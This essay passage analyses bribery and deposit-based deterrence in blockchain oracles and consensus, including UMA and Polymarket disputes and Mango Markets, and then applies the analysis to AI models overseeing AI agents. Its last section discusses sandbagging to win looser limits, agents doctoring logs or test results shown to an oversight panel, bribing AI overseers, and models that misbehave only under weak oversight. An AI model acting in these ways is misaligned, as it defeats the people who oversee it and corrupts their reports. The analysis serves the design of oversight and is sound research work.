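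The economist Kaushik Basu made a related proposal in 2011 for harassment bribes, which people pay officials to get something they are already entitled to. The law would punish the official who takes such a bribe but not the person who pays it. According to the blog Spontaneous Order, if both have committed a crime, neither can report the other without risking punishment, so both have an interest in staying silent. Immunity for the person who paid removes that shared interest.

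Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues (2014), in *Letting the briber go free*, tested immunity for people who pay bribes in an experiment that imitated a corrupt transaction. They found that immunity could significantly reduce corruption, but worked less well when the payer had little to gain from reporting or when the official could retaliate. In *Should bribe givers be let off*, published by Ideas for India, one of the researchers explains that they ran an experiment because the proposal had not become law, so nobody could compare corruption with and without it. The article also mentions the objection that legalizing bribe-giving might reduce the stigma of corruption.

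Basu's proposal to give immunity to the person who pays fits extortion better than the bribes in this comparison. A citizen who has to pay for a permit they were entitled to is a victim and may want to complain. An agent that bribes an overseer for a false approval gets what it wanted, so it has no reason to report the deal even if it has immunity. For these bribes, the immunity would have to go to the overseer who received the offer.

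Chainlink's design addresses only one of the two weaknesses that Abbink and colleagues found. A $1 million reward is a strong incentive to report, but alerts are public, so a briber who threatens overseers can see who reported and punish them. Breidenbach and colleagues sketch a version in which overseers submit alerts secretly, but the second tier still reveals who won the reward.

### Whether one refusal matters

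In Newman's model of Bitcoin, a miner who refuses the bribe has almost no effect on the result and gains little by refusing. In Chainlink's design, any one overseer who refuses can reverse the result and collect everyone else's deposits, however large the panel is.

Ordinary deposits fall between these two cases. Newman finds that having many small validators does not make an attack on Ethereum much cheaper, because those who support two conflicting records lose their deposits. Each bribe then has to exceed the deposit, as in Deb and colleagues' slashing example.

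The table compares the three arrangements, using a shared loss of 300 or deposits of 20 each.

| What an overseer gives up by accepting the bribe | Cost with 11 overseers | Cost with 101 overseers |
|---|---|---|
| A share of the panel's loss, if pivotal | 40 | 12 |
| Their own deposit | 120 | 1,020 |
| The reward for reporting the others | 1,320 | 103,020 |

Which of the two results applies therefore depends on whether someone outside the panel can later establish that its report was false, and will then take the deposits and pay the reporter. Without such a check, no one can identify the false votes, and the costs in the first row apply even if the overseers have put up deposits.

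## Deposits, penalties and who enforces them

A deposit deters lying only if liars lose it. In the Schelling game with deposits of 1,000, the vote decided who lost their deposits, so whenever the false answer won, the honest minority lost theirs and the briber owed nothing. Slashing on a blockchain takes a member's deposit based on evidence of what that member did, regardless of which side wins.

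### One third of all deposits

Deb and colleagues calculate the effect for blockchains on which a record becomes final once two-thirds of the validators have signed it. The attack they consider produces two final records that contradict each other, which is what a double spender needs. With 300 validators, each record needs 200 signatures. The two records need 400 in total, so at least 100 validators must sign both. The rules forbid this, so two signatures from the same validator on conflicting records prove guilt, and anyone can check them without knowing which record is true.

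If each has deposited $1,000, bribing those 100 validators costs more than $100,000, because a validator who accepts a bribe loses the deposit and one who refuses keeps it, whether or not the attack succeeds. With N validators who each deposit S, the cost is N/3 × S, or one third of all deposits.

Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias apply the same fraction to real systems in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*. At January 2024 prices, one third of the deposits came to $21.5 billion for Ethereum, $11.6 billion for Solana and about $30 million for Polkadot.

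The fraction comes from the voting rule. If a simple majority of 301 validators could make a record final, two contradictory records would need 151 signatures each, and only one validator would have to sign both. The guaranteed penalty would then be just one deposit.

### What the figure depends on

Attackers lose a third of the deposits only if someone can prove that a report was false and who made it, the deposit is still there, and someone outside the corrupted group will confiscate it.

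Misconduct is easiest to prove when overseers contradict themselves. Deb and colleagues distinguish faults that software can detect, such as signing two conflicting records, from faults that people have to judge, such as refusing to record someone's payments. Karakostas and colleagues point out that penalties do not help against such refusals, because nobody can produce a proof that a newcomer could check. It is similarly hard to prove that an overseer approved an agent's bad work, because the approval conflicts with the facts but not with anything else the overseer has signed. Someone has to establish the facts first.

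When votes are public, their signatures show who lied. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) defines proof of guilt as a set of messages that could not exist if the accused had followed the rules. After a contradiction, standard systems can produce such proof against at least a third of their members. Secret ballots make votes harder to buy, but they hide who should be penalized unless voters reveal their votes later, as UMA's voters do.

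Attackers may also withdraw their deposits before anyone discovers the fault. *Babylon* (2022) describes former validators who use their old coins to sign a false version of the blockchain's history. If they once held more than two-thirds of the deposits, they can make that version look final, and Deb and colleagues put the cost of corruption at zero. Blockchains such as Ethereum guard against this by rejecting any new version of the history that branches off too far in the past. A panel would have to hold overseers' deposits until any fault is likely to have been discovered. If faulty work usually takes a year to show, returning the deposits after a month would do little to deter them.

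*Babylon* adds that slashing can cost attackers no more than their deposits are worth, so it gives little protection to a new blockchain whose currency has little value.

### Three outcomes of an attack

*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) classifies attacks by how they affect the holdings of attackers and honest members. An attack is cheap if the attackers lose nothing, "expensive due to collapse" if they lose only because everyone does, and "expensive in the absence of collapse" if they lose and honest members do not.

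Suppose the attackers have deposited 40 and the honest members 60:

| What follows the attack | Attackers have left | Honest members have left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes (cheap) | 40 | 60 |
| The currency loses 80% of its value (collapse) | 8 | 12 |
| The system takes a third of all deposits, all from the guilty | 6.7 | 60 |

Bitcoin's defenders have argued that the prospect of a price crash deters attacks. Its inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, argued that anyone with enough computing power to cheat would find it more profitable to follow the rules than to undermine their own wealth. Budish and colleagues consider the evidence for such a crash weak. A newer argument is that Bitcoin's users could respond to an attack by changing the calculation that miners have to perform. Mining machines can only do the current calculation, so the change would make the attackers' machines worthless, along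 with those of honest miners.

"Expensive" here means only that the attackers lose part of what they hold. It doesn't count what they gain elsewhere, such as dollars from a double spend or winnings from a bet against the currency. An attack can therefore cost the attackers alone and still be profitable, so it is still necessary to compare the cost of corruption with the profit from it.

### When a system can punish only the guilty

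Budish and colleagues prove that whether a system can do this depends on how much the attackers hold, whether honest members are always present, and whether message delays have a known limit.

If honest members may be absent, no system can penalize attackers who hold half the deposits without also putting honest members at risk of penalties. Suppose an honest group and a dishonest group each hold half. The system has to keep working when one group is silent, so either group can produce a valid record alone. The dishonest group does this while ignoring the honest one, and publishes its record later. Someone who arrives afterwards sees two valid records, each produced as if the other group were absent, and can't tell which group was dishonest. Any rule that penalized the dishonest group would therefore penalize the honest group if their roles were reversed.

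If messages can take arbitrarily long, the limit falls to one third, even if honest members are always present. Suppose there are three equal groups, and the two honest ones cannot reach each other for a long time. Neither can wait for the other, because the system has to keep working when a third of its members are missing. The dishonest group can therefore approve one record with one honest group and a contradictory record with the other. By the time the honest groups compare records, the attackers may have withdrawn and sold their deposits, in which case even a collapse in the price would not hurt them.

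It is possible to punish only the guilty if honest members are always present, messages arrive within a known time, and attackers hold less than two-thirds of the deposits. The time limit can be days or weeks, since it applies to emergencies in which people may have to contact each other by other means. Budish and colleagues design a system that works under these conditions. It has to produce proof of guilt, deliver that proof to all honest members before the attackers can withdraw, and get the honest members to agree on a corrected record. An existing design with two rounds of voting could not guarantee that the proof would arrive promptly, so they added a third round. They also made withdrawals take longer than the longest message delay.

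In this system, attackers lose at least a third of all deposits, however much they hold. Attackers who hold 40% of deposits can keep at most a sixth of their money, and those who hold 60% can keep up to 44%. No system can guarantee a larger loss, because an attack only requires validators with a third of all deposits to provably break the rules, and the attackers' other validators can follow them.

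The two-thirds limit applies to systems that must keep working when up to a third of the members misbehave. A system that tolerates misbehavior by only 20% could punish attackers who hold up to 80% of the deposits, but members with 20% could then halt it by refusing to take part.

Ethereum helps meet these conditions by gradually taking money from validators who stop participating, which gives honest ones a reason to stay online, and by making departing validators wait to withdraw their deposits. *From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (2025) describes another system that penalizes the guilty without penalizing the honest, again provided that message delays are bounded.

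Attackers who keep some of their deposits may be able to attack again. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that if the system automatically removes the guilty after each contradiction, attackers who start with less than five-ninths of the deposits can cause only one contradiction, and those who start with less than two-thirds can cause at most two. For example, attackers who hold 55 of every 100 units deposited and lose 33.3 have 21.7 of the remaining 66.7, or 32.5%, which is just too little for another attack. Attackers who start with 66% would have 49% after the first attack and about 24% after the second.

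### How much a certain penalty deters

Karakostas and colleagues assume that the system always takes a validator's deposit once there is proof of misconduct. They study bribes that pay anyone who misbehaves, whether or not the attack succeeds. Without deposits, honesty is not an equilibrium, because a validator who expects the attack to fail can take the bribe and lose nothing. With deposits, honesty is an equilibrium if and only if no bribe is larger than the recipient's own deposit.

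A briber with a limited budget might offer a few validators bribes larger than their deposits. Karakostas and colleagues show that if the budget is at most a third of all deposits, there is an equilibrium in which those validators accept the bribes but are too few for the attack to succeed.

However, the same deposits can support an equilibrium in which everyone takes the bribe. Deposits are normally in the blockchain's own currency, which may lose value after a successful attack. Suppose a successful attack would reduce the value of a $1,000 deposit to $200, and the bribe is $300. A validator who expects the others to stay honest would lose $1,000 by accepting, and so refuses. A validator who expects the others to accept would lose only $200, since the attack will succeed anyway, and so accepts too. If all the validators share either expectation, it comes true.

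The more an attack damages the currency, the smaller the bribe needed to sustain this bad equilibrium. If the attack would make the currency worthless, the deposits do nothing to prevent the equilibrium. This is a reason to take deposits in a currency whose price does not depend on the panel's reputation, such as ether, which the proposed oracle would use.

### When the guilty control the penalty

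On a blockchain, confiscating a deposit is a transaction, and it has no effect until the validators include it in a final record. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) find in *Too Late to Slash* that when the validators who would lose their deposits control that step, deposits of any size may fail to deter an attack, even if the attackers gain very little from it.

Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that self-interested validators can find out whether enough others would join an attack before anyone creates evidence that could be used to punish them. This weakens the usual argument for slashing, which is that looking for accomplices is dangerous because a validator who signs two conflicting records to see whether others will follow has already produced evidence against themselves. If too few would join, nothing happens and nobody loses anything. If enough would, the group can carry out the attack and prevent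 its own punishment. It is then an equilibrium for every validator to look for accomplices, and a validator who expects enough others to join does better by joining than by staying honest. With some further assumptions, this remains true even if the system pays validators to report each other.

Honesty is also an equilibrium in the model. If all the other validators are honest, one that is too small to attack alone gains nothing by looking for accomplices.

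The result also requires a very large group, one that can both make two conflicting records final and decide which transactions go into them. Chung and Liu-Zhang call the share this takes the monopoly threshold. It is higher than the share needed to produce a contradiction, but they give no general figure. Where a final record takes two-thirds of the signatures, the threshold is probably about two-thirds, since a group of that size needs nobody else's approval. If so, the result is compatible with that of Budish and colleagues, whose guarantee stops at the same share.

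Several of the model's assumptions favour the attackers, who pay no transaction fees and lose nothing by tying up their money. Every transaction they need goes through in time, and the currency keeps its value after the attack. Chung and Liu-Zhang call their construction idealized and say they did not intend it for practical use. They think slashing can still be useful against carelessness, such as running the same validator on two machines.

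Karakostas and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion because in their model proof always leads to a penalty. Deb and colleagues' figure of one third depends on the same assumption. The assumption may be reasonable for a group below the monopoly threshold. Once a group exceeds that threshold, the size of its deposits matters only if someone outside the group can take them.

### Enforcement from outside

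Chung and Liu-Zhang limit their result to penalties that a blockchain imposes automatically. It does not cover courts or a collective decision by users to abandon the corrupted record and continue from a clean one, because the attackers control neither. They compare this with an ordinary secured loan, where the bank seizes the collateral and the borrower has no say.

According to Ethereum's documentation, in *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, if two contradictory records both became final, the community would have to agree outside the blockchain on which one to follow. Deb and colleagues expect this to be easy if one record appeared well before the other, because people could keep the earlier one. If the two appeared at almost the same time, people might be unable to tell which came first.

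Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden doubt that everyone would accept an outside administrator's ruling during an attack. Deciding whom to remove and which payments to reverse can cost people a lot of money, so the losers have a reason to dispute the ruling. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden therefore prefer automatic recovery, but their limits on repeated attacks apply only to attackers who hold less than two-thirds. Against a larger group, an outside decision may be the only remedy.

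The outsiders who enforce the penalties can be corrupted too. Ethereum's documentation lists bribing influential people, spreading misinformation and intimidating developers among the ways to attack the community, and says many of these attacks need very little money. As with Chainlink's second tier, bribing the enforcers may be cheaper than compensating the overseers for the deposits they would lose.

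## What happened in attacks on oracles

Paid voters have settled well over a thousand disputed questions on public oracles, and some of the answers look wrong. These cases fit the theory of bribery less well than one might expect, because journalists have found many voters who bet on the questions they were judging but hardly any who took money for a false report.

### The Ukraine minerals market

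In March 2025, people on Polymarket were betting on whether Ukraine would agree before April to give the United States access to its minerals. The market had attracted about $7 million in trading. According to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025), the implied probability of Yes rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, although Ukraine had not agreed to a deal. Users had challenged the answer Yes, but UMA's voters had upheld it.

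Polymarket itself thought the answer was wrong. It had told users that Yes would be premature without an agreement, and it later admitted that the result went against "our clarification", in a statement reprinted in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. The voters could have left the question open by choosing P4, the option they should use under UMA's *FAQs* when someone has proposed an answer too early.

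Many users blamed a "whale", a holder of a very large number of tokens. Accusers on social media counted 5 million tokens in three accounts, or a quarter of the votes. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* attributes just over 1.3 million tokens to a holder called BornTooLate.eth. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes, the total was about 20 million, and BornTooLate.eth had 6.5% of it. Both figures could be right if the first covers several accounts and the second only one, but it is less clear that the accounts had the same owner.

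Neither figure was enough to decide the question. An answer needs 65% of the votes, or 13 million of 20 million, so at least 8 million votes for Yes must have come from other people. A quarter of the votes could not even have blocked a decision, which takes more than 35%.

Those other voters may have believed that Yes was right, had bets on it, or followed the large holder for fear of ending up in the minority. *SoK* gives the last explanation, but the fear should have been slight, because UMA's penalty for a wrong vote is 0.1% of the voter's deposit. BornTooLate.eth would have lost about 1,300 tokens for being on the losing side, and someone with 10,000 tokens would have lost ten.

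CoinDesk found that nobody appeared to have made much money from the supposed attack either. Cryptonewz (2025) reported that UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack and said the oracle had worked. Polymarket called the situation "unprecedented" and promised to prevent another, but it refused to refund the losers on the grounds that "this wasn't a market failure".

This market would have looked safe to anyone comparing the cost of an attack with the profit. At May 2026 prices, 65% of all UMA tokens would cost nearly $16 million, more than twice the total ever traded on the minerals deal. Buying the oracle to win these bets would have made no financial sense, and apparently nobody did. The voters gave a premature answer anyway, using tokens they already had. Showing that a false answer is a bad investment offers little protection if voters have other reasons to give one.

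### Voters who bet on their own decisions

The most obvious conflict of interest for an oracle's voters is a bet on the outcome. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* comparison of the wallets that vote in UMA disputes with those that trade on Polymarket. At least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

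UMA's rules allow people to vote on markets in which they have a position. But UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed a prominent member known as Scout after allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets in which he had a position. He defended the practice, telling the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest".

Scout has a point, since people who bet on a question have usually read the rules and followed the news. A voter who bet on the right answer also has an extra reason to vote honestly. The *Journal*'s figures therefore presumably include some voters whose bets gave them a motive to tell the truth, as well as those with a motive to lie.

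DL News heard allegations that members of a private trading group, Poly Alpha, coordinated their votes, but could not verify them. It analyzed the ledger and found that prominent members had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and had rarely lost on them. One of them, Kylasa, was among the ten biggest winners in seven recent disputes. Kylasa denied any wrongdoing and said that members often disagreed about outcomes. Coordinated voting could produce such a record, but so could skill at predicting how UMA's voters will interpret a rule.

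Voters who already own their tokens lose only as much as a false answer lowers the token's price, but UMA expects that drop to be large. Voters cannot withdraw their deposits for a week, and UMA argues that the tokens of anyone who corrupted a result would lose most of their value before they could sell. UMA concedes in its *FAQs* that the 0.1% penalty is minor and that the real security comes from this threat of a price collapse. The minerals market is some evidence against this argument, because Polymarket kept using UMA after an answer that Polymarket itself considered wrong. By mid-May 2026, UMA had received more than 1,150 disputes from Polymarket that year, more than in all of 2025.

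There is also reason to expect the token's price to move little after most disputes. Voters mainly decide ambiguous questions, so many people will think the winning answer was right and have no reason to sell their tokens. The threat of a price collapse is therefore weakest in the cases that voters decide.

### The Iran peace market

The largest recent dispute was ambiguous in this way. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. On the weekend of June 13 and 14, 2026, both governments announced an agreement. Someone proposed the answer Yes for the contract with a June 15 deadline, and others disputed it.

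Both sides could cite the memorandum's text. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports that it declared an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" but committed the two countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. The contract excluded temporary agreements. Critics added that the formal signing came on June 17, two days after the deadline. Supporters of Yes replied that both governments had publicly confirmed a deal before the deadline. On the day of the signing, President Trump told reporters that the United States would resume bombing if he didn't like how things went.

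UMA's voters chose Yes, and the contract paid out as Yes. More than 99% of the voting power was behind Yes on June 17, while the vote was still open, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Some of the losers told CTech that they planned to go to court, and Polymarket did not respond to CTech's questions.

The complaint that a few people decided the matter rests on two different counts. Bloomberg found that nine wallets had cast about half of all UMA votes in Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. Other outlets shortened this finding. For example, Dina (2026) wrote in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine holders control half the voting power. The only detailed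 count of the Iran vote comes from Omer Agniyahu, a trader who lost about $2,300. He calculated that the largest voter had 16.7% of the votes, the top five 41.7% and the top seven 50.3%, all for Yes.

Agniyahu's figures suggest that seven participants could have prevented a decision but could not have made one alone, although he concluded that they had effectively decided the result. The seven were short of the 65% they needed, and if Yes received 99% of the votes, nearly all the other voters agreed with them. Had all seven voted No, Yes could not have reached 65%.

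UMA pays voters for matching the majority, so someone who thought the deal was temporary still had a reason to vote Yes if they expected others to. The near-unanimous vote therefore does not prove that Yes was right. The traders were much more divided than the voters.

Some voters had also bet on the outcome. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) reports that 565 participants voted and that at least three wallets had both bet on Yes and voted for it. Three wallets would matter only if they were very large or if the analysis missed many more. The true number is probably higher, because people can bet from one wallet and vote from another.

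### How much an attacker could have won

Press reports gave sums from $66 million to $479 million for the Iran dispute. The sums differ because trading continued and because some cover one deadline and others cover all of them.

| When | June 15 deadline only | All deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the dispute | up to $66 million | over $345 million |
| June 17 | over $120 million | |
| After the decision | $177 million | $479 million |

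The first row comes from 杨's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*. Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) also has the larger figure. The second row comes from The Block and the third from CTech.

These amounts measure trading volume, which counts a bet again each time it changes hands, and not what an attacker could have taken. A winning share on Polymarket pays $1. If ten people in turn buy the same share for 50 cents, the volume is $5, but the last buyer receives only $1 if it wins, a profit of 50 cents. An attacker can win at most what the people on the other side have at stake when the market closes, and in practice less, because buying many shares pushes up their price.

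Even so, the margin was thin. CoinGecko's figure of $24.4 million for all UMA tokens in circulation dates from the month before the dispute. At that price, 65% of them would have cost $15.9 million, or 9% of the volume in the June 15 contract. An attacker who could win that much would have broken even, without reselling a single token. If the tokens had kept half their value after the vote, the attack would have needed to bring in only $7.9 million, or 4.5% of the volume. (These figures ignore the rise in price that such a purchase would cause. They also assume that every token votes, whereas UMA requires 65% of the deposited tokens only.)

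The same interpretation could affect contracts with other deadlines, so someone who controlled the vote could have collected on several of them. CTech estimates that roughly $260 million was traded in the contracts that depended on whether the deal counted as permanent.

UMA's own rule limited the total profit at risk, across everything UMA judged, to about $12 million. The trading volume is not enough to tell whether the Iran contracts alone exceeded that limit, but profit at risk equal to less than 5% of the $260 million traded would have been enough. The rule would have been a reason to look more closely at this market, but not at the minerals deal, and it cannot show that anyone corrupted the vote.

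The dispute also increased the amount of money at stake. Chepkova (2026) points out in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* that Polymarket lets people trade while a vote is pending, so they can bet on what the voters will do. According to the table, more than 60% of the trading in the June 15 contract took place after the dispute began. This is the best time to buy for a voter who knows how the large holders intend to vote. An operator could prevent this by halting trading as soon as someone disputes an answer, but traders would then be unable to get their money out.

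### The Strategy market

Earlier in June 2026, UMA's voters had settled a market in which nobody disputed the facts. Bettors had wagered on whether Strategy, a company known for its large holdings of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31, but the public learned of this only after the deadline, from a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The voters chose No, and Polymarket closed the market on June 3.

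Two traders who had bet on Yes, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in New York a month later. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), they allege that Polymarket added a clarification that in effect required public confirmation of a sale by May 31, although the original rules required only a sale. They accuse Polymarket of breach of contract and deceptive practices, and want $1 for each of their shares plus legal costs. As of early July, the court file contained no reply from Polymarket.

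The plaintiffs don't claim that anyone bribed UMA's voters. If they are right, the voters may have answered honestly and still produced a false result, because someone had changed the question. Voters can override Polymarket's clarifications, as they did in the minerals market. But whoever can reword a question after people have bet on it may not need to corrupt anyone. The cost of corruption would then be what the rewording costs the operator in lawsuits and lost customers, which does not depend on the price of UMA tokens.

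### What UMA and Polymarket changed

The main reform so far limits who may propose an answer. After the dispute over Zelenskyy's suit, a UMA co-founder promised to look at reforms, according to Particle News' *Polymarket confirms no ruling on Zelenskyy suit wager and faces legal threats*. In August 2025, UMA's token holders voted to let only users on an approved list propose answers for Polymarket's markets, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025) reports that the list has 37 addresses.

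This might have stopped someone from proposing Yes in the minerals market, but the same people could still vote with the same tokens while holding the same bets. Disputes also increased. Bloomberg counted 230 disputed contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, although growth in the number of markets could account for part of the increase.

Polymarket may eventually drop UMA's voters. It plans to issue its own token, which is expected to play a role in disputes and may replace the current system, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*. A vote by the token's holders would have the same weakness as UMA's if the largest holders were also traders. UMA seems to be staying for now, since OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* covers a new UMA program that connects its oracle to the second version of Polymarket's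 contracts.

### Honest reporters and a false price

Some of the largest losses have come from oracles whose reporters did nothing wrong. Mango Markets was a trading platform on the blockchain Solana that let customers borrow against their holdings. An oracle supplied the prices, using data from several exchanges. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg bought enough of Mango's thinly traded token on those exchanges to raise its price more than tenfold within an hour. The oracle correctly reported the new price. Eisenberg then borrowed about $110 million in other currencies against his inflated holdings and withdrew it, with no intention of repaying.

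Eisenberg publicly called this "a highly profitable trading strategy" and said it was legal. He returned about $67 million under a settlement that Mango's token holders approved. US prosecutors charged him anyway, and in April 2024 a jury in New York convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions. He ruled that New York was the wrong place to try the two commodities charges, and that prosecutors had not proved that Eisenberg made a false statement to Mango, which wire fraud requires. The platform ran automatically and had no rule against what he did.

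The inequality predicts this attack well if the analyst uses the right cost. Moving the price took millions of dollars and brought in more than $100 million. But an analyst who considered only the cost of bribing the oracle's reporters could have concluded that the system was safe. Mango's exposure depended on how much money it took to move a small market for a few minutes, which its designers could have estimated from public trading data.

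Similar attacks are possible on a much larger market if the contract is sensitive enough. Polymarket offers contracts on whether bitcoin will rise or fall over the next five minutes. When the price is close to where it started, pushing it slightly at the end can change the result. *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (Heid, 2026) describes a working paper by researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University who examined about 16,000 of these contracts over two months. They estimate that manipulation moved about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones. That averages only $80 per contract, so someone assessing a single contract might well dismiss the problem. The researchers blame the design of the contracts, not prediction markets in general.

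Doctoring the evidence given to an overseer is equivalent to moving the price that an oracle reports. An agent that can alter the logs or test results that a panel relies on does not need to bribe the panel.

### Votes that someone did buy

Outright vote-buying is easier to find in elections than in oracles. EOS, a blockchain launched in 2018, lets token holders elect 21 operators, who earn newly issued tokens for running it. That September, a leaked spreadsheet appeared to show that Huobi, a cryptocurrency exchange and EOS operator, traded votes with other candidates and took a share of some of their earnings in return. Huobi denied any financial agreements with them. Block.one, which developed EOS, acknowledged the claims but called them unverified.

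If the claims were true, the arrangement would have been cheap, because each candidate could have paid for votes with the income those votes brought in. An honest candidate who paid voters nothing would have been at a disadvantage. The inequality is consistent with this, since the profit was a steady income and voters lost nothing by selling their votes.

Exchanges decided the takeover of Steem, a blockchain with its own social network, by voting with their customers' tokens without the customers' knowledge. Steem's token holders elected 20 main operators. In February 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, a company with roughly a fifth of the tokens, and the operators responded by freezing those tokens. On March 2, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with tokens that their customers had deposited, and a new set of operators friendly to Sun replaced the old one. Binance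 and Huobi soon withdrew their votes, saying they had misunderstood what they were supporting. Binance's chief executive said he had thought it was a routine upgrade.

There is no public evidence that Sun paid the exchanges, so this was not bribery in the strict sense. But the exchanges' incentives resemble those of the mining-pool manager who bears only 1% of the pool's losses, because if the takeover ruined Steem, most of the damage would fall on the customers who owned the tokens. An analyst who assumed that an attacker must buy tokens or compensate their owners would have greatly overestimated the cost of the takeover.

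Sun's opponents then copied the ledger to a new blockchain, Hive, and left out Steemit's tokens. Ethereum's documentation describes this as the response expected of users after an attack. Sun kept control of Steem, but much of its community left. His opponents imposed this penalty outside the corrupted vote, and it worked because enough people agreed on who was at fault.

Some projects also pay for votes openly. Curve, a currency exchange that runs on a blockchain, lets token holders vote on which of its markets will receive subsidies. Since 2021, projects that want a subsidy have paid voters through public websites, and many holders treat the payments as ordinary income. These are side payments, but the voters are expressing a preference rather than reporting a fact, so the projects are not paying for false reports.

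The clearest bribes for false reports are those in the Kleros pilot, which most jurors refused. Real bribes may be more common than the record suggests, because a ledger shows a payment but not its purpose, and a briber can pay in cash. But in a market where voters can bet on their own decisions, an attacker may have little use for bribes. A large holder can buy the shares that a false answer would make valuable, then vote for that answer.

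## What carries over to overseers that are AI models

The voters in those attacks were people and companies with their own money. The economic argument assumes that overseers value payments, suffer from penalties, decide separately, and have preferences that the panel's designer knows. Each assumption needs its own support when the overseer is an AI model.

### Payments and penalties

*Artificial Effort* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models did tasks that economists normally use to measure human effort. Some instructions promised money for good work and others didn't. The promise made no significant difference to accuracy. The researchers also tried the promise on models given a human persona, and they conclude that talk of payment is "inert" when the participant is a language model.

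This is evidence against assuming that an AI overseer wants money, but it does not show that an AI overseer can't be bribed. An incentive cannot make a model more accurate if it is already doing its best, but a bribe might still work because the overseer would only have to write a different report.

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that economists can reasonably treat an AI agent as maximizing what the user pays minus the cost of doing the task. It acknowledges that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it, but suggests that agents may pick up their provider's goals through training. If only the company values money, a side payment can work only if it reaches the company or an employee who controls the overseer. The earlier results on wages and deposits would then apply to whichever of them receives the payment.

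A model might also respond to whatever counts as success in its task. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) sets up experiments on this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and other models. An agent can pay to look something up before its team decides, and the experiments vary the cost and the agent's share of the team's output. For example, a check that costs 6 and brings the team 10 is worth doing for the team, but not for an agent that receives only 5 of the 10. A model that skips the check is responding to its official score, but it might still ignore a side payment, which is not part of that score.

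*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that penalties can deter even an agent that doesn't care about the law, as long as the agent knows about the penalty and the penalty would hinder its goals. For example, an agent that needs a budget to finish its work has a reason not to lose it. By that test, a deposit deters an AI overseer only if losing it would hinder something the overseer is trying to do. If the overseer's operator put up the deposit, the operator bears the loss and still has to find a way to make the overseer honest.

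None of these papers settles whether an AI overseer would sell a report. That takes experiments in which agents can make deals.

### When preferences and abilities are both unknown

In Tirole's model, the principal knows that the engineer wants money and that the engineer can count faulty parts. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies AI agents whose goals and abilities the designer doesn't know.

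The designer first commits to a rule. The agent then makes a report about itself, receives an instruction, may learn more about the situation, and acts. The rule sets a reward for each combination of report and action, and a reward of minus infinity forbids the action. A report can be anything the designer observes before relying on the agent, such as a test score, an interview or a track record.

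Bergemann and colleagues leave open what an AI system's preferences are. They may be whatever training has reinforced, or just a compact description of the system's consistent choices, like the preferences economists infer from a shopper's purchases. Measured preferences can also change with the prompt. The model assumes that the agent values the reward, so it cannot show whether real AI overseers do.

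It also assumes that an agent can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but cannot pass a test that is beyond its ability. Tirole's model has the same asymmetry, since the overseer could hide proof but not fabricate it. An AI overseer that can find a certain kind of fault can likewise pretend to have missed it. There is good evidence that agents can hide ability, since Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Whether agents can fake ability depends on the test, because a model that had already seen the answers could look more capable than it is.

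One of the paper's examples shows why the asymmetry matters. Suppose the designer uses a test of ability, scored up to 100, to set a limit on what a model may do, such as a spending limit. If abler models are also more biased, the best limit might be 75 for a model with ability 75 but only 70 for one with ability 100. The abler model would score 75 on purpose to get the looser limit. The designer then does just as well without the test, setting one limit for every model. If abler models are less biased, the best limit rises with ability, so no model gains by underperforming. The designer then does as well as if it had known everything from the start.

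A model may underperform because it understands how its score will affect its treatment, but Bergemann and colleagues point out that selection can produce the same behaviour in a model that doesn't understand this. If developers retrain or remove the models they catch, the models that remain will include some that misbehave only when oversight is weak. Penalties in training can therefore change a model's behaviour without making it honest.

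### What the revelation principle says

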